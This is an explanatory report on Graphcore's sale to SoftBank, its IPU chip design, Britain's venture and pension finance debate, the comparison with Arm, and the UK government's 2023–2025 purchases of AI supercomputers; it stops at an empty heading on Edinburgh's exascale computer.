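# Graphcore's sale to SoftBank and the debate over Britain's sovereign AI computing capacity

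## Graphcore and its sale to SoftBank

Graphcore is a British company that designs computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded it in Bristol in 2016, and for some years investors and journalists saw it as a possible rival to Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the field. In July 2024 SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, bought Graphcore for less than its investors had put into it. People in British politics and finance have argued ever since about why this happened. Some blame a shortage of large investors in Britain, some a government that would not buy British chips, and some a product that did not sell. The argument matters beyond Graphcore because Britain, like many countries, wants more control over its compute, meaning the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and the machines that supply it.

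Such control is usually called "sovereign", which can mean three things. It can refer to who owns the chip designer, and in that sense SoftBank's purchase was a clear loss for Britain, although American and Asian investors already held stakes in Graphcore. It can refer to who owns the machines, since a government that buys a supercomputer decides who uses it, even if Nvidia designed the chips. Or it can refer to who can cut off supply, and a country may have that power without owning either the designer or the machines. American export controls, for example, forced Graphcore out of China in 2023, while it was still independent, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*. Graphcore had counted on China for growth. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Graphcore's chips and is due to continue under SoftBank, according to Outlook Business' *Graphcore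 to Invest $1.3Bn in India, Opens First Bengaluru Office*. British ownership of Graphcore therefore could not have guaranteed Britain a supply of chips.

### The chip and its software

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI systems need. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying one large grid of numbers by another. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, as a sequence of these multiplications with simpler steps in between. Often one grid holds the model's weights, the values it learned in training, and the other holds the text or image it is processing. Multiplying any two individual numbers is easy, but there are billions of these multiplications and most don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor.

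Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for drawing images on screens. A GPU applies the same instruction to many numbers at once and keeps most of its data in separate memory chips beside the processor. Moving data between the two takes time and electricity. Toon and Knowles designed the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) to avoid as much of this traffic as possible. The second generation, from 2020, had 1,472 cores (small processors that work independently) and 900 megabytes of memory on the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore*. Peddie's *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank* explains that every core computes with the data in its own slice of memory, and all the cores synchronise at set intervals before the next round begins. Because the cores can follow different instructions, the design suits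 irregular work, such as running a model in which many weights are zero, where a GPU would waste computation on the zeros.

In raw arithmetic, the chip came fairly close to Nvidia's A100 of the same year, with 250 trillion operations a second against 312 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. Peddie considers the architecture sound and attributes the failure to sales. XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* is less favourable. It found the IPU faster and more power-efficient than Nvidia's chips on some workloads, slower or less efficient on others, and not significantly better overall. That is a serious problem for a newcomer, because customers want a large gain in return for changing supplier.

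Graphcore built the IPU around a modest amount of fast on-chip memory, just as customers began to run increasingly large models that did not fit in it. A model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards, but at two bytes each its weights fill 14 gigabytes. Holding them takes sixteen chips with 900 megabytes apiece, before any working data. The IPU could also use outside memory, but only through a separate gateway chip, as XPU.pub points out, whereas a GPU connects to its memory directly.

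Graphcore also had to compete with Nvidia on software. Researchers usually write programs in a general framework such as PyTorch, and another layer of software translates them for the chip. Nvidia's layer is CUDA, which programmers have used and extended for many years. Graphcore had to write its own, Poplar, and persuade people to trust it. A laboratory that moved from CUDA to Poplar had to adapt and retest its code and retrain its staff, and it had far fewer people to ask if something broke. Developers prefer the system with the best tools, and tools improve fastest where there are most developers, so an early lead tends to grow. Peddie thinks the switching costs were prohibitive whatever the merits of the chip. An investor quoted by UKTN (2022) similarly called Nvidia's technology "the safe bet".

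Buyers also worried about support. In March 2024 the cloud company HyperAI accused Graphcore of backing out of a partnership. Among other complaints, it said it could no longer get the technical help it had been offered earlier because Graphcore had dismissed so many engineers. This is only one side's account of a commercial dispute, but it illustrates the risk of relying on a small supplier in financial trouble.

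An unusual chip might have succeeded. Peake's list of the designs that had won real deployment by 2026 includes GPUs, the in-house chips of Google and Amazon, and chips from two American startups, Cerebras and Groq, but not Graphcore's IPU. Like Graphcore, both startups put a lot of fast memory on the chip. Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI, and Nvidia absorbed Groq's team and technology in a $20 billion deal.

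### From the first chip to the survival warning

*Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* (Toon, 2026) dates the idea for the company to a lunch Toon had with Knowles in a pub in Bath in January 2012. The two spent the next couple of years travelling to meet AI researchers, many of whom invested their own money. The individual investors included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and two founders of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, which suggests that people who understood the technology took it seriously. Companies House's *Company Overview for GRAPHCORE LIMITED (10185006)* gives 17 May 2016 as the date of incorporation. Microsoft became the first customer in 2018.

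Larger investors also backed Graphcore, which raised about $700 million in all. Published totals range from "over $600m" to a little above $700 million. Its last big round, in 2020, raised $222 million and valued the company at $2.8 billion.

Sales never came close to justifying that figure. Revenue was $10 million in 2019, according to XPU.pub, and lower in the years that followed. UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023), citing the company's accounts, reported that revenue fell from $5 million in 2021 to $2.7 million in 2022. The loss before tax in 2022 was $204.6 million, or about $76 for every dollar of sales.

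Microsoft's withdrawal caused much of the damage to Graphcore, though its timing is unclear. BusinessCloud reports that Microsoft dropped Graphcore's chips from its cloud data centres in 2020, while Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) reports that a "landmark deal" with Microsoft fell through in 2022. Microsoft's engineers may have stopped using the chips well before the commercial agreement ended. Either way, Graphcore lost the one customer whose use of its chips might have reassured others.

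Graphcore blamed the wider economy for weak demand, according to Alliance News. That explains little, because customers were spending heavily on AI chips from other companies. By the time Graphcore was looking for a buyer, Nvidia had reached a market value of about $1.7 trillion (Computing, *UK AI chipmaker seeks buyer, report*), largely by selling hardware for the same purpose.

Graphcore cut its workforce by 21 per cent, to 494 people, and closed its offices in Norway, Japan and South Korea. In October 2023 its directors formally warned that, without new funds by May 2024, there was "material uncertainty" over whether it could carry on as a going concern, meaning a business able to keep paying its bills (Data Center Dynamics, *Graphcore's losses grow, AI chip company seeks new funding to survive*). The company had ended 2022 with $157 million in cash and short-term investments (Bloomberg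 Law, *UK’s Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens*, 2023). At that year's rate of loss the money would have lasted about nine months, though an accounting loss can differ from the amount of cash a company uses.

By then the Silicon Valley firm Sequoia Capital had written its stake down to zero. Baillie Gifford had halved the value of its stake and Schroders had cut the value of its own by a quarter, Sifted reported. In XPU.pub's view, Sequoia's decision put off others who might have provided more funding.

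Sales were already falling in 2021 and 2022, when Graphcore still had much of the money from its last funding round, so a shortage of capital cannot be the whole explanation for its decline. Toon told reporters in 2024 that the "missing ingredient" had been "scale and level of investment", and that Graphcore had reached 500 people while competing with companies that had tens of thousands. Former employees told Sifted that the company had made poor decisions on commercial and technical strategy, in a market that had moved against it. These accounts can both be true, since more money would have paid for better software and a chip with more memory, but Graphcore would still have had to decide to build them.

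### The deal of July 2024

Graphcore had been looking for a buyer since February 2024, at a price above £400 million (about $500 million). Toon (2024) announced the sale on 11 July in *Graphcore joins SoftBank Group to build next generation of AI compute*. Graphcore became a wholly owned subsidiary of SoftBank and kept its name and its Bristol headquarters. Toon said that the deal had passed a government national security review and that the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers, had approved it. The security review gave ministers a formal chance to object to foreign ownership of the company, and they let the sale go ahead.

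Neither side disclosed the price. Most early reports gave it as $500 million, a figure Toon called inaccurate without offering another. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported $600 million, and the trade paper EE Times reported $400 million. All three figures are less than a quarter of the 2020 valuation and are consistent with the account of Sifted's sources, who said the price was below the nearly $700 million that investors had put in.

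That shortfall determined what Graphcore's staff received for their shares. Investors in startups usually hold preference shares, which entitle them to be paid before ordinary shareholders when the company is sold. Employees usually hold ordinary shares or options on them. In a simplified example, investors have put $700 million into a company and own 80 per cent of it, while founders and employees own the other 20 per cent in ordinary shares. Each investor may either take the original money back or share in the sale price like everyone else. At a valuation of $2.8 billion, the ordinary shares appear to be worth $560 million. If a buyer pays $800 million, the investors do best by taking their $700 million back, which leaves $100 million for the ordinary shares. If the buyer pays $600 million, the investors are entitled to all of it, which is still less than they put in, and the ordinary shareholders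 receive nothing.

The real terms were certainly more complicated, but the outcome was the same. Toon confirmed that employees with ordinary shares, whether as stock options or restricted stock, would receive nothing from the deal. He said he would receive a payout himself.

The investors received more than their most recent valuations of their stakes. Chrysalis Investments was due about $56 million, and its managers credited the "downside protection" of its shares, the mechanism in the example above. Schroder British Opportunities Trust got 22 per cent more than its most recent valuation. Molten Ventures, an early backer, received $26 million, according to Alliance News. That was around £20 million at the exchange rate of the time, less than the £24 million it had invested and a small fraction of the £113.5 million at which it had valued the stake in 2022.

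Reactions in July 2024 were divided, partly because people were judging different things. Peter Kyle, who had become science secretary days earlier, called the sale a "welcome end to the uncertainty that has faced Graphcore and its employees". He conceded that it was also a reminder of the work still needed to make Britain the best place to start and grow a business. Ben Barringer, a technology analyst at the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, called it "another bitter blow" in the BBC's *Pioneering British AI chip designer bought by Japanese firm*. The first blow, in this account, was SoftBank's purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2016. Barringer was concerned about the City, because London wanted a large technology company to list on its stock exchange and had lost another candidate.

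Dan Ridsdale, head of technology at the research firm Edison Group, called the sale "good news for UK tech and Graphcore". He argued that Nvidia dominated generative AI but the industry would need viable competitors. Graphcore would need substantial capital to become one, he said, and SoftBank was willing to take the risk. Toon agreed and presented the deal as new investment in Britain, though he also complained about British pension funds.

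Barringer and Ridsdale could both be right, since a sale can be bad for the London Stock Exchange and good for an engineering team in Bristol that might otherwise have run out of money. None of these first reactions addressed whether the sale had made Britain less able to secure chips in a crisis. Graphcore was selling so few chips in 2024 that Britain had little supply to lose, but the country gave up a say in whatever the company might design later.

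### Graphcore under SoftBank

SoftBank has invested heavily in Graphcore since buying it. The largest known payment came on 10 April 2026, when Graphcore issued a single new share for $457 million, about two thirds of what it had raised from all its investors as an independent company. Digital Today, citing a CNBC report, says a company spokesperson confirmed that the money came from SoftBank. A person familiar with both companies described the payment as part of the funding Graphcore was to receive that year, so there may be more.

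Graphcore then began hiring, slowly at first. Endole's *Graphcore Limited*, a summary of official filings, lists 342 employees for the fifteen months to March 2025, 91 fewer than in the previous period. In *Graphcore to invest £1bn in India, creating 500 semiconductor jobs*, Toon (2025) then announced an engineering campus in Bengaluru and investment of up to £1 billion over ten years, and said that the British workforce would double to around 750. The British High Commissioner attended the opening of the campus on 6 May 2026. By the end of July, the company had nearly 1,000 staff and another new centre in Austin, Texas, and was due to move into a purpose-built headquarters in Bristol in September.

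The sale has so far gone roughly as Ridsdale hoped for British jobs, but Endole lists SoftBank as the controlling owner. As of early 2026, it also listed a board of four, two of whom lived in Japan and the United States. Knowles had left the board in August 2025. Toon stepped down as executive chair on 31 July 2026, leaving Marcus McElroy in charge, and co-founded BlankPage Capital, a venture capital firm for semiconductor and AI companies. Neither founder now runs the business, and SoftBank would decide whether to move its work out of Bristol.

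The same filings show turnover of £70.8 million for the fifteen months to March 2025, up from about £3 million in the previous accounts. Endole gives no breakdown, and payments from SoftBank for design work would explain the rise at least as well as sales of IPUs to customers. The figures alone therefore do not establish a commercial recovery.

There is also no obvious product behind it. In his farewell post, Toon writes that the company "has continued to go from strength to strength" but mentions no new chip or customer. He mentions none in his announcement of the Bengaluru campus either, and neither does Gandhi (2026) in *Graphcore's Bengaluru Campus opens its doors*.

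The most likely candidate is Izanagi, SoftBank's project to build its own AI processor. Design & Reuse, citing Bloomberg, wrote that prototypes were due in the summer of 2025 and chips would be ready to ship in 2026, and presumed that both Arm and Graphcore would contribute. Peddie writes that Graphcore is developing Izanagi with Ampere, another chip designer that SoftBank owns, and that the chip will go into Stargate, the $500 billion data centre programme that SoftBank announced with OpenAI and Oracle. Graphcore has not confirmed this in any of the three posts.

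Peddie calls the demand guaranteed because SoftBank controls both sides of the transaction. If he is right, SoftBank has solved the problem that Graphcore could not solve alone, since an owner that also builds data centres can place the first large order itself. But "guaranteed" seems too strong, because OpenAI and Oracle are partners in Stargate and both have good reason to prefer chips that already work with their software.

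Graphcore is one of Europe's older AI chip companies and now has a second chance to compete. In *Europe's AI chip moment*, Harold (2026) compares it with younger British firms such as Fractile and Olix, and thinks it has years of experience with silicon, software and customers that they lack, including experience of getting things wrong. Graphcore's most recent commercial chip is still the Bow, released in 2022.

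## Scale-up finance and the comparison with Arm

Toon criticised British investors well before he had to sell Graphcore to a foreign one. In March 2022 he gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, and the transcript appears in *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy* (2022). Graphcore still had money from its 2020 funding round at the time, so his argument was not just an excuse for the sale.

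### Toon's argument

Startups raise money in rounds labelled Series A, Series B and so on. Toon had no complaint about the early rounds. He said a company with 15 slides could raise $30 million from venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young private businesses, while 200 slides might win a few hundred thousand from a government scheme. From around Series C, companies need much larger investments, and few British investors make them. Graphcore therefore raised money abroad, and Canada's Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan led its last big round.

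Toon said that companies tend to move closer to their investors, who like to be near the businesses they back and press founders to relocate. He said jobs and skilled people move too, and the eventual stock market listing often goes abroad. He thought London had improved, but that nobody had yet shown that a technology company could list there at a valuation of tens of billions and grow to hundreds of billions. He argued that British pension funds should put less into property and more into growing businesses, and asked why pensioners in other countries should benefit from Graphcore's success rather than those in Britain.

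Suranga Chandratillake, a partner at the London venture firm Balderton Capital, gave evidence beside him and largely agreed. He said that when British companies raise £100 million or more, the vast majority of the money comes from abroad. He compared two developers of self-driving cars whose founders he considered similarly impressive. Oxbotica, in Oxford, raised about £82 million in its first three rounds, while Aurora, in California, raised $693 million in the same period. He thought British companies with foreign investors more often succeed than get stripped of their technology, but that "the success happens elsewhere".

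This argument combines two separate complaints. One is that British companies raise less than their American rivals, which harms the companies. The other is that their money comes from abroad, which may not harm a company but can mean the country loses tax, jobs and control. Graphcore had neither problem in the way Toon described, since it stayed in Bristol throughout and raised about as much in total as Aurora had in those three rounds.

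### The evidence for a national shortage

British pension funds held about half of their assets in UK shares in 1997 and now hold less than 5 per cent, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Bleeding to death* (2025). Sir John Bell, a medical scientist who advises on science policy, blamed an accounting change that made employers show older "defined benefit" schemes, which promise a fixed retirement income, on their own balance sheets. Employers then wanted investments that would not swing in value, so the schemes moved into government bonds.

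Newer "defined contribution" schemes give each worker a pot whose final value depends on how its investments perform. A scheme for people in their thirties can wait for risky companies to grow, but many British schemes are too small to employ specialists and have competed on low fees. In September 2024 the schemes held 2 per cent of their assets in unlisted British companies. The committee reported that pension funds supply 72 per cent of venture capital in the United States and 10 per cent in Britain, less than the British government supplies directly.

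Saul Klein, a venture capitalist and government adviser, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Britain builds the engine and puts the plane on the runway but pays for only 20 per cent of the fuel, so 80 per cent of the economic value goes abroad (*Financing and scaling UK science and technology*, 2025). Irene Graham of the ScaleUp Institute, a research body, told the committee on the same day that growing companies were short of around £15 billion a year.

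MPs on the Business and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Investing in the UK economy* (2026), which found that Britain had £3 trillion in pension assets but still failed to finance many of its businesses. The report repeats a claim by the writer Will Hutton that other companies acquire 94 per cent of Britain's scale-ups before they reach maturity. About half of the buyers are foreign. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the other half are British and most successful startups everywhere end in a sale. Showing that Britain is unusual would require a comparable American figure.

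The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, told the committee he had seen nothing to support the general claim that businesses struggle to raise money. He had invested in more than 100 young companies himself, according to a transcript from UK Parliament. His view can be reconciled with the pension figures, which show that British institutions supply little of the money, because a strong company could still raise £200 million from Canadian and American investors.

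### What pension reform has changed

Governments of both main parties have accepted Toon's diagnosis and tried to redirect pension money. In the Mansion House Compact of July 2023, 11 pension providers said they would aim to invest 5 per cent of their default funds in unlisted companies by 2030. A default fund holds the contributions of workers who have not chosen another fund. After a year the providers had allocated only 0.36 per cent, according to mallowstreet's *Mansion House 2 comes with demand for UK assets pipeline*.

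A second agreement, the Mansion House Accord, followed in May 2025. Seventeen pension providers said they would put at least 10 per cent of their default funds into private markets by 2030, including 5 per cent in Britain, according to Actuarial Post's *Pension industry unites under new Mansion House Accord*. Torsten Bell, the pensions minister, told Parliament he expected this to bring £25 billion to Britain (Bell, 2026, *Pension Funds*). The promise is voluntary and depends on there being enough suitable investments.

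On paper, the Accord is going well. By October 2026 the providers had 6.6 per cent of the relevant assets in private markets, including 3.3 per cent, or £11.1 billion, in British private markets, according to Financial News' *Mansion House Accord signatories hold £22.1bn in private markets after first year* (2026). At the funds' current size, they need to invest another £5 billion to £6 billion in Britain to raise the British share to 5 per cent.

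But "private markets" covers property, infrastructure and loans as well as shares in companies. A provider could meet the target with wind farms and student flats, without buying shares in a chip designer. Louis Taylor, head of the state-owned British Business Bank, expected infrastructure and property to come first and called venture capital "quite a hard sell". The £3 billion of British investment that Legal & General, AustralianSuper and Nest announced in October 2025 fits his expectation. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee noted that they had earmarked only £100 million of it for companies.

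The older Compact is therefore the better measure for a company like Graphcore, because it counts only shares in unlisted companies. Stapleton (2026) reports in *Mansion House Accord private capital allocations rise to 6.6% of DC assets* that private capital firms still called progress on the Compact "disappointing" in October 2026. In May, their trade body, UK Private Capital (2026), had reported that only a few venture funds had received money from any British pension fund.

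The Pension Schemes Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gives the government some power of compulsion. It requires the larger multi-employer schemes to have at least £25 billion in their main default fund by 2030, with some exemptions, according to Linklaters' *Pension Schemes Act 2026*. The theory is that bigger funds can afford to hire people who understand technology companies. The Act also lets ministers set investment targets for default funds, but Parliament capped these at 10 per cent in private assets and 5 per cent in British private assets. Ministers cannot use the power before 2028, and it lapses in 2032 if they have not used it by then, according to Stapleton's *Parliament agrees Pension Schemes Bill paving way for Royal Assent*. The caps match the Accord, so ministers can only enforce what the industry has already promised.

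The pension industry attributes the slow progress to a shortage of assets worth buying. Silcock (2026) reports in *Let's take TPR concerns seriously* that the Pensions Regulator found in September 2026 that the supply of suitable British assets did not match the demand the Accord creates. Silcock warns that forcing schemes to buy before good investments exist could leave savers worse off. The argument over Graphcore is a small version of this dispute between founders, who say there are too few investors, and investors, who say there are too few good companies.

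### Capital or product

Graphcore found plenty of willing investors and raised roughly $700 million. Much of the money came from abroad, but some came from British investors, including Baillie Gifford, Schroders, Molten Ventures and Chrysalis. In 2024 Toon told reporters that Graphcore had been "successful in raising capital" but that the amount was "tiny" beside what the major companies in the field had, Sifted reported. He was surely right about the gap. Designing an advanced chip costs a great deal before the first sale, and a rich company can survive a bad generation of chips that would bankrupt a small one.

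Former employees instead blamed the company's commercial and technical choices. The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict much the same events. A company that is short of money falls behind on its product, and investors are reluctant to fund a company with a weak product.

The best evidence would be a comparison with foreign chip startups at the same stage. If American companies with similarly low sales and similar test results raised large sums on good terms in 2022 and 2023, then being British probably hurt Graphcore. If they struggled too, the cause was something else, perhaps the worldwide fall in venture investment after interest rates rose. Notes from investors who turned Graphcore down would also help. They would support Toon if they showed that investors admired the chip but had no fund large enough to back it, and the former employees if they showed that investors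 had called potential customers and heard they were staying with Nvidia.

Without those records, the next best evidence is how companies with plenty of money treated Graphcore. Microsoft had ample capital and could use Graphcore's chips without investing in the company, yet it stopped using them. Sequoia had ready access to Silicon Valley's growth money and still wrote its stake down to nothing. Both decisions look like judgements about the product or its market. They don't completely refute Toon, because more money in 2018 or 2019 might have produced better software by the time Microsoft decided. But that is a much narrower claim than saying that British pension funds let Graphcore fail, and someone would have had to invest even more heavily before the company had significant sales.

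SoftBank is now giving Graphcore the money it lacked, which partly tests whether more funding would have helped it succeed. A new chip that sold well to outside customers would strengthen Toon's case considerably, but Graphcore had not announced one by July 2026.

His question about pensioners also looks different now, because SoftBank paid less than investors had put in altogether. A British pension fund that had joined the 2020 round would have bought in at more than four times the highest reported sale price. Venture capital relies on a few huge winners to pay for many failures, so one bad investment is not an argument against it. Klein made this point to the peers by citing a study of 64,000 listed companies, in which 2.4 per cent accounted for all the gains. But the same finding helps explain why pension funds like index funds. A fund with a handful of venture stakes can easily miss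 every winner, whereas an index fund cheaply holds every large listed company, including the winners among them.

The reforms also came too late for Graphcore. Around the time of the sale to SoftBank, the Compact's 11 signatories had £219 billion in their default funds, of which 0.36 per cent, or less than £800 million, was invested in unlisted companies of every kind. Graphcore alone had already spent a sum equal to most of that.

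### The sale of Arm

People who see Graphcore's sale as part of a pattern usually cite Arm first. Arm, which is based in Cambridge, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies for fees and royalties. Almost every smartphone contains its technology. SoftBank bought it in 2016 for £24 billion.

Steve Furber, who led the development of the first Arm processors in the 1980s, compared the sale to "selling the crown jewels" on the University of Manchester's policy blog that year. He had nothing against SoftBank and expected Arm to flourish, but he was concerned about control. The board of a listed company can negotiate with its many shareholders, he argued, but after a takeover it must do what its single owner says. Theresa May, the new prime minister, said the deal was in the national interest and took it as a sign that Britain could prosper outside the European Union.

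James Anderson, who managed Scottish Mortgage Trust at Baillie Gifford, blamed Arm's management for listening to "short-term shareholders". His firm held more than 10 per cent of Arm, which he called Britain's only serious chance of building a global technology giant. MoneyWeek's *How Britain abandoned its technology companies* (2026) describes him as the only major investor to object strongly. The others were glad to take 40 per cent more than the market price. Many fund managers had distrusted technology since the crash of 2000, and pension funds wanted to swap shares for government bonds. The retreat by pension funds that Toon complained about therefore contributed to Arm's sale too, but in Arm's case they were selling a successful company rather than declining to fund a risky one.

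SoftBank gave formal undertakings, binding under the takeover rules, to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to double Arm's British workforce within five years. Arm is still based in Cambridge. It hired heavily in Britain while the jobs pledge was in force, though it is less clear whether its workforce there had doubled by the deadline in September 2021. Six months later, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15 per cent of its staff worldwide, with most of the losses in Britain and the United States. Such a pledge can bind an owner for a few years, but the owner is free to change its plans afterwards.

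In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion, which alarmed other chip companies because many of them compete with Nvidia and depend on Arm's designs. The British government ordered a national security review, the competition authorities in Britain and the European Union investigated, and the American Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the deal. The companies abandoned it in February 2022. Although Arm was no longer British-owned, Britain still had some control over who bought it next, which it shared in this case with American and EU regulators.

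SoftBank instead listed Arm on Nasdaq in New York in September 2023. According to MoneyWeek, the listing valued Arm at £40 billion, and SoftBank kept 90 per cent of the shares. Arm's shares have since risen more than sixfold, which implies a value of around £240 billion for the company. If it were listed in London, it would be by far the largest company on the London Stock Exchange. SoftBank still controls Arm, which ministers continue to describe as a British success.

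Those numbers suggest that Anderson was right, but it took years for this to show. Between the purchase and the listing, Arm's value grew by about 7.5 per cent a year, a respectable but unexceptional rate. Most of SoftBank's gain came after 2023, during the AI boom. A British pension fund would have had to hold its shares through seven fairly ordinary years to benefit, and an independent Arm might not have done as well.

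### Where the parallel fails

SoftBank bought both Arm and Graphcore. In both cases it kept the headquarters and much of the design work in Britain, but took control of strategy and the right to any future gains. Furber's point about a single owner applies to Graphcore as much as to Arm.

Arm was profitable and listed, and could have carried on as it was, whereas Graphcore had very few customers and large losses, and had warned publicly that it might run out of cash. Arm had also grown with little venture capital. Dr David Connell, a Cambridge researcher, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Arm was one of several British companies to have avoided or delayed raising any, and argued that companies funded by their customers are easier to keep in the country.

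Keeping Arm British only required stopping its sale. More patient shareholders could have done that, as could founders with a second class of shares carrying extra votes, which London's listing rules have encouraged since 2024, or a minister with the power to block the deal. Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, told the peers he was surprised that the government had let Arm go. But blocking Graphcore's sale in 2024 without offering money would probably have bankrupted the company. Lord Vallance, the science minister, similarly warned the peers that forcing companies to stay can end up "killing them, because they cannot get investment".

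Baillie Gifford's involvement with both companies casts doubt on the idea that Britain lacked only bold investors. The firm was large, British and unusually keen on technology, the kind of investor Toon said the country needed. It opposed the sale of Arm but could not prevent it. It also invested in Graphcore, then wrote down its stake by half before the company was sold.

More investors like it might well have kept Arm independent, since the outcome depended on how shareholders voted. They would have given Graphcore more time, but the company would still have needed customers for its chips. Toon said in 2024 that SoftBank could help with access to big customers, which had been a problem for years. Klein, himself an investor, told the peers that the most valuable thing a young company can get is a purchase order.

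## The state's purchases of AI computers, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 the British government could have ordered chips from Graphcore. It had just promised hundreds of millions of pounds for AI computers. It put the largest of them on the edge of Bristol, Graphcore's home city, but used Nvidia chips.

### The £900 million and Toon's letter

An expert panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, carried out the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). It found that British researchers shared fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while a single European machine had 14,000. The panel called for a national pool of AI computers, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), with at least 3,000 top-grade accelerators by summer 2023, and for an exascale computer by 2026. An exascale computer can do a billion billion precise calculations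 a second and is used mostly for scientific simulation. The government then promised £900 million for the two projects in its March 2023 budget.

The panel mentioned Graphcore as an example of British expertise in energy-efficient computing. In the same passage, it suggested that the state could be a "buyer of first resort", buying new products before private customers will risk it. The American government did this in 1962, when it bought integrated circuits in bulk and helped computing grow rapidly. But the panel recommended the approach only for green technology, and wanted to see how it worked there before the government tried it elsewhere.

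On 31 March, Toon (2023), in *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute*, asked Rishi Sunak to direct a large percentage of the budget to British technology companies, to include British AI accelerators in the new machines alongside GPUs and ordinary processors, and to resist large foreign companies that were trying to edge British ones out. He argued that engineers who trained at Arm had gone on to found other British hardware firms, and that Graphcore could have the same effect. He also named American government laboratories, Argonne, Sandia and Pacific Northwest, that had invested in a variety of AI chips, including IPUs, to explore research that GPUs did not suit.

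Toon also accused Nvidia of supplying GPUs to British researchers at low cost to shape their habits and shut out other suppliers, but he gave no prices. The review offers him some support, as it mentions that universities and the NHS had free access to Cambridge-1, a supercomputer that Nvidia owned. Low prices would have reinforced Nvidia's lead in software. But they also help universities with little money, and a newcomer has just as much reason to offer them.

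Toon offered to reserve up to 3,000 Graphcore IPUs for the project in a data centre in South Wales, where they were "installed and ready to go". He did not mention a price. The number matched the panel's minimum. eeNews Europe reported that Graphcore had shown a large language model running on its hardware the week before, so the machines could do the kind of work researchers wanted.

### What the government bought

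The government responded by ordering AI computers the following autumn. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how the largest order came about. At the start of July 2023, officials asked supercomputing centres whether any of them could house a big AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol was already building another computer in a science park's car park, where it had 5 megawatts of power available. It proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs. Officials asked for the largest machine the power supply would allow, and the number of GPUs grew to 5,448.

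The university awarded the contract to the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in mid-October, after a quick tender. The choice of chip seems to have come earlier. Bristol had proposed GPUs in July, and in August *PRESS: UK to spend GBP100 million on artificial intelligence chips* (Rosenvinge, 2023) relayed a Telegraph story that officials were close to ordering up to 5,000 GPUs from Nvidia. The story also named AMD and Intel, but not Graphcore, as companies in talks with the government.

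Ministers announced the purchase on 1 November 2023, as the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. According to the UK Government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost making British AI supercomputing 30 times more powerful*, they had tripled the AIRR's budget to £300 million, including £225 million for Isambard-AI. McIntosh-Smith and his colleagues put the full cost, including electricity and staff, at more than £300 million over five or six years.

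The rest of the AIRR was Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge with 1,024 Intel accelerators. Dell built it with Intel and StackHPC, a small British software company, and it opened in February 2024. In Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn*, Paul Calleja, who runs research computing at the University of Cambridge, said he chose Intel partly to avoid being locked in to Nvidia. He thought Britain should spend two thirds of its hardware money on the market leader and one third on building up alternatives. Intel's software lets researchers write code that runs on chips from several makers, which makes it easier to change supplier later.

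Intel and Dell had offered to pay for the whole first phase of Dawn. Calleja called this a "win-win", because Intel got its technology into use and the government got an innovative machine. Toon accused Nvidia of a similar practice, but Intel was a challenger. Graphcore probably could not afford to give away a thousand chips to win users, as Intel could.

The AIRR therefore met part of one of Toon's requests. It contained a mix of chips, but none of the accelerators were British. It did include Arm's technology, because each of Isambard-AI's "superchips" combines an Nvidia GPU with an Nvidia processor based on Arm's designs.

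### The case for buying Nvidia

The buyers had good reasons. Their specification required "mature software stacks", meaning well-tested software at every level between the chip and the researcher's own program. They also expected many users to come from commercial cloud services, where those users had been working on GPUs. These users could start on Isambard-AI with their existing code.

Graphcore's 3,000 chips were also much less capable than one would expect from their number. If they were second-generation chips, they had about 2.7 terabytes of on-chip memory in total. HPE built Isambard-AI from 1,362 nodes of four superchips each, and three of those nodes have nearly as much memory. The comparison is a little unfair to Graphcore because it leaves out the slower off-chip memory that its IPUs could also use.

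Delivery time also mattered, but the full Isambard-AI machine was a year late. HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023) gave summer 2024 as the opening date. A first batch of 168 superchips was running by the end of March 2024, but Peter Kyle did not launch the full machine until July 2025, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). This was still quick compared with the three to five years that University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives as the usual time for a machine of this size. Graphcore's systems in South Wales could presumably have been in use by the summer of 2023.

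The strongest argument against buying from Graphcore was its finances. Its directors issued their warning about its survival in October 2023, the month Bristol signed with HPE. Bristol needed support until about 2029 and could hardly have relied on such a supplier. A large order would have made Graphcore safer. If the government had followed Calleja's rule and spent a third of Isambard-AI's budget on IPUs, Graphcore would have received £75 million, more than 30 times its 2022 revenue. But even if the chips had cost nothing to make, that would have covered less than half of its 2022 loss.

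A small purchase is easier to defend. The review had recommended that regional supercomputers offer a wide range of AI chips, beyond those in the biggest national machine. Buying a few hundred IPUs for one of them would have risked little money and let British researchers test the chip on their own problems, as the American laboratories did. The purchase would not have saved Graphcore, but good results might have helped the company find other customers.

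### Edinburgh's exascale computer

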